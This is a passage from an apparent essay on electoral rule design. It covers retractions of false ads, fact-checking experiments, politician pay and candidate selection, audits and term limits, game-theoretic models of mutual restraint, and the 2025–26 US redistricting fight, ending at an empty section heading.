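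A correction restores the honest candidate's chances only if it reaches the people who saw the lie. Ng found that retractions in the Australian Capital Territory were less prominent than the original advertisements. If 100,000 people see a false advertisement and 10,000 of them see the retraction, at least nine tenths of the advertisement's effect survives, even if all 10,000 believe the retraction. A rule could require the advertiser to run the correction in the same places as the advertisement and spend as much on it. The Senedd's Standards of Conduct Committee also wanted the government to look for ways to make candidates correct the record during a campaign.

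The most severe penalty is losing the seat. In 2010 the Labour MP Phil Woolas won an English constituency by 103 votes after his leaflets accused his Liberal Democrat opponent, Elwyn Watkins, of seeking support from Muslim extremists. Six months later, an election court found that Woolas had broken the 1983 law, cancelled the result and barred him from the House of Commons for three years. The penalty gave other politicians reason to take notice, but Woolas's party kept the seat, because Watkins stood again in the new election and lost to a different Labour candidate.

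Wales may get a similar penalty through its new recall system. The Welsh Government's *Senedd Cymru (Member Accountability and Elections) Act 2026*, an online guide, explains that voters will be able to remove a member who receives a prison sentence of a year or less. If the order makes lying punishable by prison, a convicted winner might face such a vote. However, the recall system is not yet in operation, and a campaign with little to lose may still risk a ruling after the election rather than lose the election itself.

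### Fact-checkers as a deterrent

Even without a law, journalists can expose false statements, and politicians may fear the publicity. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested this in *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), an experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine American states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local partner. Before the November 2012 elections, they sent a random third a series of letters about the damage a bad rating could do to their reputations and careers. Another third received letters that mentioned a study of politicians' accuracy but not fact-checkers, and the rest received nothing.

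Nyhan and Reifler then counted the legislators who got a negative PolitiFact rating or whose accuracy someone questioned publicly. Just over 1% of those warned about fact-checkers were in this group, compared with just under 3% of the others. The risk had fallen by more than half, but from a low level. About five of the warned legislators were in the group, and at the others' rate there would have been about 11. The measure also includes only falsehoods that somebody noticed, so the warned legislators might have told fewer of them, or told them where no journalist was listening.

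The letters probably worked by making legislators think about a risk they usually ignored. If so, the effect could fade once they learn how rarely anyone checks them, or how little a bad rating harms them. Fact-checks correct voters' beliefs more easily than they change votes. Oscar Barrera and colleagues, in *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (2020), showed 2,480 French people misleading claims that the presidential candidate Marine Le Pen had made about immigration. Correct figures improved their knowledge but did not reduce their support for her. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), Nyhan and colleagues found that corrections made even Donald Trump's supporters more accurate about the facts he had misstated, but no less favourable to him.

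Both experiments measured how a few corrections affected people's opinions shortly afterwards, so they could have missed a small shift that would decide a close race. But their results suggest that the ten-point loss from a ruling in the example above is too high. If a candidate lost only two points from a ruling, they would still gain from a lie worth five points, even if the regulator caught every lie. Groundless complaints would also do less harm.

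Politicians respond to fact-checks even where voters don't. In *Fact-Checking Politicians* (2022), Andrea Mattozzi, Samuel Nocito and Francesco Sobbrio describe a randomised experiment they ran with a leading Italian fact-checking organisation. Politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a fact-check exposed a false one. But they also made fewer verifiable statements, so part of the improvement may have come from being vaguer.

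### From false statements to misleading ones

A legal ban gives candidates the same reason to become vague, or to mislead voters with true statements. A candidate who can't say that his opponent voted to close a hospital can say instead that it closed a year after she voted to cut its budget, without mentioning that the cut was tiny and the building unsafe. South Australia's law doesn't cover such a claim, because it bans only statements that are both inaccurate and misleading. Welsh ministers could prohibit misleading statements as well. But the law professor Jeremy Horder warned in his evidence on the bill that deciding whether a statement is misleading always involves a value judgement, so a broader ban would probably lead to more mistaken rulings against honest candidates.

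A count of false statements would not detect a shift from false statements to misleading true ones. It is better to collect a random sample of leaflets and advertisements before and after the ban, show each one to ordinary voters, and ask them factual questions about it. Suppose that before the ban, 30 leaflets in 100 contain a false statement and another 20 mislead most readers with true ones. If these figures become 10 and 38 after the ban, it has cut false leaflets by two thirds, but the number that mislead has fallen only from 50 to 48.

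If that happens, the designer could give a candidate attacked in an advertisement the right to a short reply in the same newspaper, or to the same online audience, at the attacker's expense. The regulator would only have to decide whether the advertisement was about her, which takes minutes. Dishonest candidates could also use this right to deny true accusations, but voters would at least see both versions before they voted.

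## Bringing more honest people into office

How much politicians can gain from vice affects who runs for office as well as what they do once elected. An honest person values a seat for its pay, its prestige and the chance to do some good. Someone willing to exploit the seat can expect the same pay plus whatever he can extract, so he should be prepared to spend more to win it. A rule that makes office less profitable to exploit might therefore improve the field of candidates even if no one is ever caught breaking it.

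### Paying to get in

Fehrler and colleagues tested this reasoning in a laboratory election with 308 participants. Each round had three voters and two parties, with two politicians in each party. The two politicians in a party first bid up to 100 points for its nomination, and each one's chance of winning equalled their share of the total bid, as in a Tullock contest. The two nominees then promised the voters part of a 270-point budget, and the voters chose between them. The winner received 50 points for holding office and could divide the budget freely, regardless of any promise.

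Suppose a dishonest politician would keep the whole budget, an honest one would hand it all over, and voters can't tell them apart. Either would have an even chance of winning the election if nominated. Office is worth 320 points to the first but only the 50 points of pay to the second, so the nomination is worth 160 points to the first and 25 to the second. If each knows what the nomination is worth to the other, they bid in proportion to these values, and the dishonest politician wins it 86% of the time. Tripling the pay to 150 points would cut his chance to 74%. Capping what the winner can keep of the budget at 70 points would cut it to 71%, without raising salaries.

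The participants differed less than this, but in the direction the theory predicts. When voters could not see the bids, politicians who bid ten points more gave voters about six points less and fell about 7.5 points further short of their promises. The pattern was the same in the roughly half of rounds where nobody had to pay their bid, so high bidders weren't just making up for what they had spent. All the politicians had to say what they would give voters before they knew whether they had been nominated, so Fehrler and colleagues could compare winners of the nomination with losers. They found that the winners could be expected to give 10.4 points less, or 9% of the average transfer.

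Fehrler and colleagues describe the 9% as the cost to voters of adverse selection. The cost is half that when compared with choosing nominees by lot, because a lottery would pick the less generous politician half the time. But the lower bidder often wins a Tullock contest, and they estimate that the gap would grow to about 30% if the higher bidder always won.

In other sessions, voters could see each nominee's bid, and they distrusted high bidders. Bidding ten points more lowered a nominee's chance of election by about 2.6 percentage points. The gap between winners and losers of the nomination shrank to 0.6 points, which chance could easily explain and which was significantly smaller than when bids were hidden. But bidding and lying were not significantly less related than with hidden bids, and voters did not receive significantly more on average.

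Making parties publish what contenders spend on a nomination is promising but unproven. Real contenders can hide spending, and an honest person who badly wants to do the job will look as suspicious as a dishonest one. The experiment also left out re-election, which gives voters a chance to punish broken promises. In a summary from the University of Bath, the researchers suggest finding ways to make campaign promises binding, which would reduce what a liar gains from office.

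### When honest people don't stand

Voters may knowingly elect a crook because nobody better is running. *Bad politicians* (Caselli and Morelli, 2004) builds a theory on this possibility. Its formal model concerns competence, but an earlier version, *Bad Politicians* (2000), applies the same reasoning to honesty. In that version, voters can recognise honest candidates and always prefer them, so any honest person who stands is elected. Whether honest people stand depends on how office compares with private life.

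Suppose private citizens earn 100 each and office is worth 90 to an honest person after campaign costs. If every official were corrupt, each citizen would lose 40 in bribes. Private life would be worth 60, so more honest people would run for office. They would keep entering until private life was also worth 90, which happens when each citizen loses ten and a quarter of officials are corrupt. If the government raises officials' pay by five, each citizen loses only five and the corrupt share falls to an eighth.

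Stricter anti-corruption rules do worse in this model. A rule that halves the bribes a corrupt official can take also makes private life more comfortable, so some honest officials return to it. Half the officials are now corrupt, and citizens still lose ten each. The rule helps citizens only if it is strict enough to bring the loss below ten even when every official is corrupt. This follows from Caselli and Morelli's equation, though they state it in reverse, predicting that costlier corruption draws more honest people into politics. The result depends on people seeking office partly to escape paying bribes, which may happen in a few very corrupt countries but can't be common elsewhere.

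Their explanation of why bad politicians persist is more convincing. Politicians' prestige depends partly on the reputation of politicians in general, and honest people don't enjoy working with crooks. If all her colleagues would be corrupt, an honest person might value office at 55 and private life at 60, so she stays out. If they would all be honest, she might value office at 105 and private life at 100, so she stands for office. Two countries with the same laws and the same kinds of people could therefore end up with honest politicians in one and corrupt politicians in the other. A pay rise of six would make office worth 61 in the corrupt country, so honest people would begin to stand. This would make office more attractive to other honest people, until they held every seat. The country could then cancel the pay rise, because they would still prefer office to private life.

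Corrupt politicians would have to vote for the pay rise, and Caselli and Morelli show that they may prefer to keep office unattractive, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off, because better rewards would bring in rivals who could beat them. They can do this by holding down pay, or by leaving their successors large debts and an incompetent civil service. Such scheming is hard to distinguish from ordinary caution. Pay in American state legislatures changed in only 41% of the state-years that Caselli and Morelli examined between 1980 and 1998, but honest legislators also worry about how a pay rise will look to voters. Having an independent body set politicians' pay would avoid the problem in either case.

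In *Candidates, Character, and Corruption*, Bernheim and Kartik (2014) drop the assumption that voters can recognise an honest candidate. Their candidates differ in honesty (how much they dislike selling out to special interests) and public spirit (how much they care about other citizens). Voters cannot observe either trait when someone first runs. In an earlier draft, *Special Interest Politics and the Quality of Governance* (2007), they work out who runs for office when campaigning is cheap.

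If interest groups pay large bribes, so many people stand that each has only a small chance of winning. Only those who would gain most from office still choose to stand, and all of them are as dishonest as possible. Some care a great deal about the public and would work hard for it while taking bribes. Bernheim and Kartik call them "Paines", after a corrupt senator in the 1939 film *Mr. Smith Goes to Washington*. The others, "Scoundrels", care only about themselves. An honest and public-spirited person stays out, because she would have the same small chance of winning and would gain nothing from bribes. But if bribes are small, there is an equilibrium in which she stands unopposed.

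Higher pay does not improve this field of corrupt candidates. Everybody values the money equally, so more people stand but the proportions of Paines and Scoundrels stay the same. If an honest candidate would otherwise have stood unopposed, a large enough pay rise can make things worse by attracting dishonest rivals whom voters can't distinguish from her.

Anti-corruption rules can help in this model, but perhaps not at first. While bribes are very large, reducing them takes the same amount from Paines and Scoundrels, so the mix of candidates doesn't change. As bribes shrink, a Paine stops profiting from them before a Scoundrel does, because he minds the harm a bribed decision does to the public. After that point, further cuts discourage only Scoundrels, and the average candidate gets better. A reformer who measured the quality of candidates after the first cuts could wrongly conclude that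 the policy had failed.

The two theories differ on pay mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what voters know. If voters can spot honest candidates, each honest candidate that higher pay attracts will displace a crook. If they can't, higher pay attracts more candidates of both kinds. A pay rise is therefore a better investment where voters can check candidates' records, for example because most have already served in a local office with published audits.

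### Why India and Denmark differ

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that Indian students who cheated on a simple task were more likely to want government jobs. In the 2014 version of the study, 669 final-year students in Bangalore each rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that only 1% of honest students would have reached. Those who appeared to cheat were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

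To test whether cheating at dice for small sums predicts corruption at work, Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 165 government nurses whose attendance had been checked at random by inspectors. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent. Direct questions about attitudes to corruption predicted neither absence nor dice scores, presumably because people know what answer they are supposed to give. A government could not just add the dice task to its entrance exam, because once a job depended on the result, dishonest applicants could avoid detection by reporting average rolls.

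Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, found the opposite pattern among Danish students. The more honest students preferred public service, while the dishonest ones cared more about money and leaned towards better-paid private jobs. Barfort and colleagues concluded that higher public pay in Denmark would attract more dishonest applicants.

Opportunities for corruption could explain the difference. Hanna and Wang point out that Indian government pay depends largely on seniority, and that dishonest officials can add to it illegally. Denmark is one of the least corrupt countries, so a dishonest official there can add little. Caselli and Morelli suggest that an honest person may also find it more satisfying to work in a clean service. In the following example, a private job is worth 100. A dishonest official can take 30 in bribes in the corrupt service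 and none in the clean one. An honest official gets satisfaction worth 10 in the corrupt service and 25 in the clean one.

| Value of a government job | Government pays 80 | Government pays 105 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt service, honest graduate | 90 | 115 |
| Corrupt service, dishonest graduate | 110 | 135 |
| Clean service, honest graduate | 105 | 130 |
| Clean service, dishonest graduate | 80 | 105 |

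At the lower salary, only the dishonest graduate applies to the corrupt service and only the honest one applies to the clean service. Raising pay attracts the other graduate in each case, so the corrupt service's applicants become more honest on average and the clean service's become less honest. The Danish result is therefore a poor reason to oppose better pay in India.

Two countries are too few to establish this explanation, since India and Denmark also differ in job security, private wages and the standing a government post gives a family. A better test would compare offices within one country, such as a customs service where bribes are common and a statistics office where they are rare. Both studies also asked students what jobs they wanted, and few of those students will ever run for parliament.

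### Pay and candidates in Brazil and Italy

The best field evidence on elected politicians comes from countries where pay jumps at a population threshold. A constitutional amendment in Brazil in 2000 capped local councillors' pay at 20% of a state legislator's in towns of up to 10,000 people and 30% in towns of up to 50,000, with higher caps for larger towns. A town just over the first threshold could pay its councillors 50% more than one just below it. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan used these caps to estimate the effects of pay in *Motivating Politicians* (2009). They found that higher pay brought more competition for seats and better-educated councillors, who also got more done.

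In Italy, mayors' pay rises by more than a quarter when a town reaches 5,000 people. In *Do Better Paid Politicians Perform Better?* (2013), Stefano Gagliarducci and Tommaso Nannicini compared towns above and below that threshold between 1993 and 2001. The higher pay attracted better-educated candidates, and the mayors ran their towns more efficiently. Italian mayors could serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors could not be working harder just to keep the job. By comparing first and second terms, Gagliarducci and Nannicini concluded that most of the improvement came from attracting more capable people.

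Both studies measured education and performance, which are poor proxies for honesty. In the version of Caselli and Morelli's model that includes both competence and honesty, a pay rise can increase one while reducing the other. When pay is too low to attract anyone with both qualities, voters must choose between candidates who are honest but incompetent and candidates who are competent but dishonest, and a modest rise changes the mix. An educated mayor may also be better at hiding theft. These results support paying politicians decently, but they don't show that doing so attracts people who refuse bribes.

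Federal grants to Brazilian towns also jump at population thresholds, and Fernanda Brollo and colleagues found in *The Political Resource Curse* (2013) that larger grants led to more corruption and less-educated candidates for mayor. Higher pay and larger grants both make office more valuable, but they had opposite effects on who stood. This fits the theory that the source of the reward matters, since an honest mayor benefits from a higher salary but not from a chance to steal more. Where a town is getting extra money anyway, auditors should arrive before the next candidates decide whether to stand.

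### Rules that help bad politicians hide

However well a country attracts honest candidates, some crooks will win office, and voters then need to find out who they are. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1999 that voters use elections both to punish bad conduct and to choose good people, and that these aims can conflict. Timothy Besley and Michael Smart examined the conflict in *Fiscal Restraints and Voter Welfare* (2007). A restraint that makes a bad politician behave well before an election also makes him look like a good one, so voters are more likely to re-elect him.

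A town limits mayors to two terms, and 40% of its possible mayors are crooks. A crook can steal ten in either term, but values money next term at 80% of money now. Voters remove any mayor who openly steals and replace him with a newcomer from the same pool. Without audits, a crook prefers ten now to a second term worth eight, so he steals in his first term and loses office. The town then introduces an audit before each mayor's re-election, with an expected penalty of three. Stealing in the first term is now worth seven, which is less than eight, so a crook waits until his second term to steal.

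| Average loss to the town | First term | Second term | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No audit: crooks steal at once and lose office | 4.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Audit: crooks steal nothing until re-elected | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Audit: crooks use overpriced contracts until re-elected | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

Without the audit, crooks do less damage in the second term, because voters have replaced them and only 40% of the replacements are crooks. The audit keeps every crook in office for both terms, but it is still worth having if crooks behave perfectly in the first term. In the last row, however, a crook spends his first term giving his friends overpriced contracts that the auditors miss, which cost the town six but bring him only one. He looks clean, wins re-election and then steals ten, so the town would have been better off without the audit.

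The audit does more harm than good when this hidden damage exceeds four. If only 10% of possible mayors were crooks, that threshold would fall to one, because a newcomer would very likely be honest, so keeping a hidden crook would be a bigger mistake. If nearly all of them were crooks, replacing one would rarely help, and the town should focus on making whoever is in office behave. Attracting honest candidates therefore makes it more important to identify the dishonest ones.

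Term limits have a similar trade-off. Bernheim and Kartik object that term limits force voters to give up mayors who have proved better than average. The limits also discourage public-spirited people, who could expect re-election, more than Scoundrels, who could not. With a one-term limit, every crook in the example town would steal at once, and the town would lose eight over the two terms, more than in any row of the table. But Bernheim and Kartik also cite Michael Smart and Daniel Sturm's argument that term limits can help voters, because a selfish politician with less to gain from re-election has less reason to imitate a good one. This argument is stronger where politicians could otherwise stay for decades and where voters reliably notice bad conduct.

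A town can also reduce the conflict by continuing to audit mayors after their last election. If the expected penalty were three in both terms, the crook would gain 5.6 by waiting and seven by stealing at once, so he would steal in the first term and reveal himself, as he did without audits. If the penalty in the second term were more than ten, even a crook whom voters had failed to recognise would have no reason to steal after re-election. Such a penalty would have to deter mayors like Puerto Rico's, who behaved well before an election and then took advantage of their clean reports.

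## Making restraint depend on the rival's restraint

A rule that binds only one of two rivals can leave that side worse off than if there were no rule. In the contest worked out earlier, vice doubles the effect of effort. If using it lowers a candidate's payoff by k = 1, two unbound candidates both use it, each wins half the time, and each has a payoff of 1.25. Now suppose an ethics code stops only one of them. A regulator who counts offences would see an improvement, because the number of users has halved. But the candidate who obeys the code now wins only one election in three, and her payoff falls to 1 while her rival's rises to 3.

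The code can even lead a rival who had abstained from vice to start using it. If the downside of vice were 1.5 for him, he would gain on balance only by using it against an honest opponent. He would therefore abstain while she used vice and start once the code had stopped her.

One way around the problem is *conditional restraint*, giving up a tactic only as long as the rival gives it up too. It can work without a regulator, but only if the rivals expect to meet again.

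### When fear of retaliation is enough

Suppose two parties face each other at every election, with the same payoffs. A party that uses vice against an honest rival gets T = 3. If both abstain, each gets R = 2.25, and if both use vice, each gets P = 1.25. In a single election, each does better by using vice whatever the other does. Over many elections, each could instead abstain until the other uses vice, then use it at every later election.

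Whether this works depends on δ, the weight a party gives to the next election compared with the present one. A party that keeps abstaining gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A party that breaks the arrangement gets T once and P from then on:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Abstaining is at least as good when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

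δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 0.43

The weight is patience multiplied by the chance of a rematch. A candidate who values the next election 80% as much as this one and has an even chance of a rematch has a weight of 0.4, which is just too low. An equally patient party that is sure to face the same rival has a weight of 0.8. Parties can therefore sustain some kinds of restraint that individual candidates can't, unless the party's leader is about to retire and cares only about the present election.

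Permanent retaliation is a severe threat, and it also hurts the party that carries it out. Suppose instead that both parties go back to abstaining after a while. A party that breaks the arrangement gains 0.75 at once and loses 1 in each election of retaliation. For restraint to hold, the weight a party puts on the next election relative to the current one must be at least 0.5 if retaliation lasts two elections, and at least 0.75 if it lasts only one.

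A politician who would never use vice in any circumstances can't make this threat, so her rival has nothing to fear from her. (Whether it would be right for her to retaliate is a separate, moral question.)

### False alarms and unequal weapons

Parties sometimes see violations that did not happen. If this occurs at one election in ten and retaliation is permanent, restraint has a 35% chance of surviving ten elections, even if both parties behave well. Shorter retaliation would limit the damage, but it would also deter less.

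Missed violations cause the opposite problem. If a party notices only half of its rival's violations, the weight needed to sustain restraint under permanent retaliation rises from 0.43 to 0.6. If false alarms also occur in one election in ten, it rises to 0.7.

The threat of retaliation may also be too weak. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that parties that want to stay in power sometimes pass up legal ways of tilting elections because each fears what the other would do in return. A constitution can't replace this fear, because its drafters can't foresee every legal trick. According to an earlier draft of the paper, deterrence breaks down when the law gives one party more opportunities to target particular groups of voters and those groups overwhelmingly support the other party. For example, if a state may close polling stations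 in cities and nearly all city voters favour one party, only the other party gains from closing them.

Under the formula, if the stronger party would still get 2 after its rival retaliated, instead of 1.25, the weight it needs to give the next election rises from 0.43 to 0.75. If it would get 2.25 or more, retaliation leaves it no worse off than mutual restraint did, so it won't hold back however patient it is.

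### Texas redraws its map, and others reply

American states redraw their districts for the House of Representatives after the census every ten years. A legislature that controls the lines can *gerrymander* them, packing the other party's voters into a few districts or spreading them thinly over many. Both parties did this, but mostly only once a decade. In *Hardball and/as Anti-Hardball* (2019), the law professor David Pozen cites Republican redraws in Colorado, Georgia and Texas in the mid-2000s as exceptions. He counts them as possible cases of *constitutional hardball*, meaning legal or arguably legal tactics that break norms of government for partisan gain.

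In 2025 President Donald Trump urged Texas Republicans to redraw their map before the 2026 midterm elections, in which the party would be defending a narrow House majority. "Just a very simple redrawing, we pick up five seats," he told reporters (Cameron, 2026, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*). Governor Greg Abbott gave a different reason, citing a Justice Department letter that argued some existing districts were racially discriminatory. He signed the new map in August.

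California's Democrats replied with a map designed to gain them five seats. An independent commission drew the state's districts, so the Democrats needed voters' permission to replace its map. In November 2025, 64% of voters approved the change through Proposition 50, officially named the Election Rigging Response Act. Virginia's Democrats, reacting to a new map in North Carolina, proposed an amendment that would let the legislature bypass the state's bipartisan commission if another state redrew its districts mid-decade. The commission would regain its power after the 2030 census.

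Virginia's voters narrowly approved the amendment in April 2026, but the state supreme court threw it out in May by four votes to three. The legislature has to pass an amendment twice, with an election in between, and early voting in the 2025 election had already begun when it passed this one the first time. Virginia therefore voted under its old map.

Everyone can see when a state adopts a new map, but people can disagree about whether it is an attack on the other party, a response to one, or neither. Some states redrew their maps for other reasons, or said they did. Ohio's constitution required a new map because the previous one had lacked bipartisan support. A Utah judge imposed one after finding that the legislature had violated a voter-approved ban on gerrymandering. The chairman of Florida's Republican Party told Cameron that its map reflected population changes since 2020 and an undercount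 in the census.

In April 2026 the US Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection for majority-Black districts, and four southern states quickly adopted new maps. Republicans hoped to gain up to 15 seats from the maps still in force by November, according to *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (Associated Press, 2026).

| State | Who approved the map | Intended gain | What happened |
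| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | Legislature, August 2025 | Republicans 5 | Republicans won one of the five and lost two seats they already held |
| Missouri | Legislature, September 2025 | Republicans 1 | A petition forced a referendum; the state used its old map, and voters rejected the new one in November 2026 |
| North Carolina | Legislature, October 2025 | Republicans 1 | Democrats held the targeted seat and took seven others |
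| Ohio | Bipartisan commission, October 2025 | Republicans 2 | Democrats held both |
| California | Voters, November 2025 | Democrats 5 | Democrats gained five |
| Utah | Court, November 2025 | Democrats 1 | Democrats gained one |
| Virginia | Voters, April 2026 | Democrats 4 | The state supreme court blocked it before the election |
| Florida | Legislature, May 2026 | Republicans 4 | Democrats won at least three of the four |
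| Tennessee | Legislature, May 2026 | Republicans 1 | Republicans won the targeted seat but lost another |
| Louisiana | Legislature, May 2026 | Republicans 1 | Undecided until runoffs on 12 December; Republicans are likely to gain it |
| Alabama | Legislature, with the US Supreme Court's permission, June 2026 | Republicans 1 | Democrats held it |

Of the 15 seats that Republicans targeted, then, Democrats won at least 11. Republicans certainly took two, one in Texas and one in Tennessee.

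Texas went ahead even though Governor Gavin Newsom had made clear that California would respond. The threat was weak, partly because Democratic states had given up the power to retaliate quickly. The Texas legislature needed less than six weeks from the start of its first special session. California needed a referendum. Virginia needed two votes in the legislature, an election and a referendum, and its attempt still failed. Excluding maps that courts blocked, Republicans aimed to gain 15 seats and Democrats six. Commissions had made elections fairer within California and Virginia, but as long as Texas had no commission, they also restrained only one side in the national contest. Trump was also focused on the short term, since he wanted to keep the House for the last two years of his presidency.

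In December 2025, 21 Republicans in Indiana's Senate joined all ten Democrats to reject a map drawn to win the state's two Democratic seats. Trump had threatened to support challengers to anyone who opposed it. Five of the seven Republican opponents who sought renomination in 2026 lost. So a politician who restrains herself may have more to fear from her own party than from her rivals. In this case, her restraint would also have helped her party, because on the 2026 results Democrats would have won at least seven of Indiana's nine seats under the rejected map.

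### Separating the maps from the national swing

Democrats won at least 257 of the House's 435 seats, their highest total since 2008. Many commentators concluded that Republicans had drawn "dummymanders", maps that help the other party. We can't tell from the seat totals whether this is right, because they reflect both the maps and a large national swing against the Republicans.

Suppose a state's voters divide evenly between two parties. Under the old map, one party wins six districts by 20 points each and loses four by 30. It redraws the lines so that it wins eight by 10 points and loses two by 40. Opinion then shifts against that party by the same amount in every district.

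| Change in the party's margin | Seats under the old map | Seats under the new map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 | 8 |
| −5 points | 6 | 8 |
| −15 points | 6 | 0 |
| −25 points | 0 | 0 |

The new map is better than the old one in an ordinary year but disastrous in a bad year. In a terrible year the choice of map makes no difference, because both would fail.

In *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, the elections analyst Sean Trende (2026) estimated what would have happened under earlier maps. He compared each district's result with its 2024 presidential vote, took the median swing in the state, and applied it to the old districts. In North Carolina the swing was about 17.4 points, enough to give Democrats ten of the 14 seats under an earlier map. They won 11 under the new one, so the redrawing may have lost Republicans a seat. In Texas he found that Democrats would have kept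 all five targeted seats under the old map, and that Republicans would probably have lost the same two seats anyway. Although Republicans' total in Texas fell by one, the new map therefore seems to have left them with one more seat than the old map would have.

The same method suggests that California's retaliation achieved little in 2026. Trende estimated that the swing alone would have cut the state's Republicans to five seats, or perhaps four, under the commission's map. In Utah, the court's map gave Democrats a safe seat in Salt Lake City but packed their voters into it, whereas three Republicans could have lost under the old map.

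Trende called his method imperfect. It assumes that the same candidates would have run and that new voters would treat an incumbent as the old ones did. The Associated Press gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Monica De La Cruz, one of the two Texas Republicans who lost, ran in a district with the same share of Trump-inclined voters as before, but about three in five of its voting-age residents were new to it. She might have done better among people who already knew her. Redistricting may also have angered some voters, as one of the targeted Florida Democrats said it had.

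Other estimates also suggest that the maps helped Republicans. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, found that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. According to Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn't Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), the *New York Times* put the gain at between four and seven seats and judged that the maps had backfired only in North Carolina, and barely there. Before the election, the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos told Cameron to expect an advantage of roughly nine seats, while Nichols (2026) reported in *Republicans see shrinking boost from redistricting* that Republicans privately feared a gain of only one.

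A gain of four to seven seats did not change who controlled the House in 2026. But after the 2024 election, Republicans had a majority of 220 to 215 and would have lost control if they had won three fewer seats. Older gerrymanders matter too. In Texas, Democrats won about 53% of the votes for the House in 2026 but only 14 of the 38 seats. Part of that gap may reflect where people live, but a map can protect the party that drew it even when that party fails to win the seats it targeted.

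### Whether the redrawing will stop

The disappointing results have made both parties more cautious. Most Democrats who spoke to Punchbowl News would stop redrawing maps if Republicans did, according to Political Wire's *Redistricting War Cools After Midterms* (2026). But they had not agreed on a formal strategy, and some still wanted to redraw Wisconsin's map, which they regard as a Republican gerrymander. Indiana's Republican governor, Mike Braun, who had pushed for a new map in 2025, said only an idiot would expect the idea to return in the next session. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos suggested that Republicans may now be more reluctant to redraw maps mid-decade, according to Lee's *What Democrats' Sweeping Midterm Wins Could Mean for the Redistricting Battle* (2026).

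Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, wants Congress to ban both partisan gerrymandering and mid-decade redrawing within a year. Until then, he said, Democrats are "not going to unilaterally disarm", as ABC News reported in *After mid-decade redistricting backfires for Republicans, Democrats split on redrawing congressional maps* (2026). Maryland's voters approved an amendment in November that allows a new Democratic map in 2028, and New York's legislature has taken the first step towards one. Mississippi's Republican governor expects his state to redraw before its 2027 elections.

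This is a pause more than an agreement. Republicans seem to have learned that redrawing maps works badly in a year when voters turn against them, and that lesson will influence them less when the national mood shifts in their favour. If fear of retaliation were holding them back, they should stay cautious even when they lead in the polls, so a new Republican map in a good Republican year would show that it wasn't.

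### A pledge that cost the candidate it helped

In the 2012 US Senate race in Massachusetts, the Republican senator Scott Brown and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, restrained each other without any law. Both wanted to keep out advertising by outside groups, which they had no power to ban, so in January they signed a "People's Pledge". If an outside group ran a television, radio or online advertisement that supported one of them or attacked the other, the candidate who benefited would pay half its cost to a charity chosen by the opponent.

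The penalty gave candidates a reason to tell their own supporters to stay out. If a friendly group spent $100,000 on Brown's behalf, his campaign would lose $50,000. That loss could cancel the benefit of the group's advertisement, because American broadcasters have to offer candidates their lowest rates in the weeks before an election, while outside groups often pay much more. If a candidate's dollar buys twice as much airtime as a group's, the $50,000 would have bought his campaign as much airtime as the group got for $100,000, and the payment would also embarrass him.

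Brown paid twice that year. The larger payment, about $35,000, followed radio advertising by the American Petroleum Institute. Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, calculated that outside groups accounted for about 9% of spending in the race, compared with around half or more in close Senate races in Ohio, Virginia and Wisconsin. Massachusetts differed from those states in other ways, so the pledge may not explain the whole gap, but outside groups had strong reason to spend heavily on such a close and important race.

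Groups could still spend money on leaflets and telephone calls, which the pledge did not cover. A hostile group could also, in principle, run a feeble advertisement for a candidate just to make him pay. The greater weakness is that either side can refuse to sign. When Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire in 2014, his opponent, Jeanne Shaheen, proposed a similar pledge and he turned it down. A candidate who expects more outside help than the opponent will usually refuse, so pledges are least likely in races where outside help is most unequal.

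### Arizona's extra money for outspent candidates

Arizona tried to remove the advantage of heavy spending by funding the other candidate's response. Under a law that voters passed in 1998, candidates who agreed to campaign on public funds received an initial grant. If a privately funded opponent spent more than that grant, the state gave the publicly funded candidate about 94 cents for each extra dollar, until her total public funding reached three times the initial grant. Spending by outside groups against her or for her opponent could also trigger the payments.

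Suppose a candidate's grant is $100,000 and her opponent spends $150,000. In a Tullock contest between equally able candidates, he would win 60% of the time without the extra payments. With them, she has $147,000 and he wins 50.5% of the time, so he gains almost nothing from the extra spending. The payments offset money better than they offset dishonesty. If vice made his spending twice as effective, he would still win 67% of the time with the payments, compared with 75% without them.

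In *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down the extra payments by five votes to four. The majority held that they burdened free speech, because a candidate who spent more to speak triggered state funding for his opponent's answer. Justice Elena Kagan replied in dissent that the law stopped nobody from speaking and paid for more speech. The majority objected to the same feature that made the design effective, which was that spending more would no longer buy an advantage. Arizona kept the initial grants, which do not depend on what the opponent does.

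The political scientist Michael Miller had already shown in *Gaming Arizona* (2008) that privately funded candidates avoided the effect of the payments by holding back spending until late in the campaign, when their opponents would have little time to use the money. A response that comes too late doesn't deter this spending, just as it doesn't deter lies told in the last week before an election. A designer who can still use this kind of rule should track when candidates spend as well as how much.

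### A ban on bribery that began with one country

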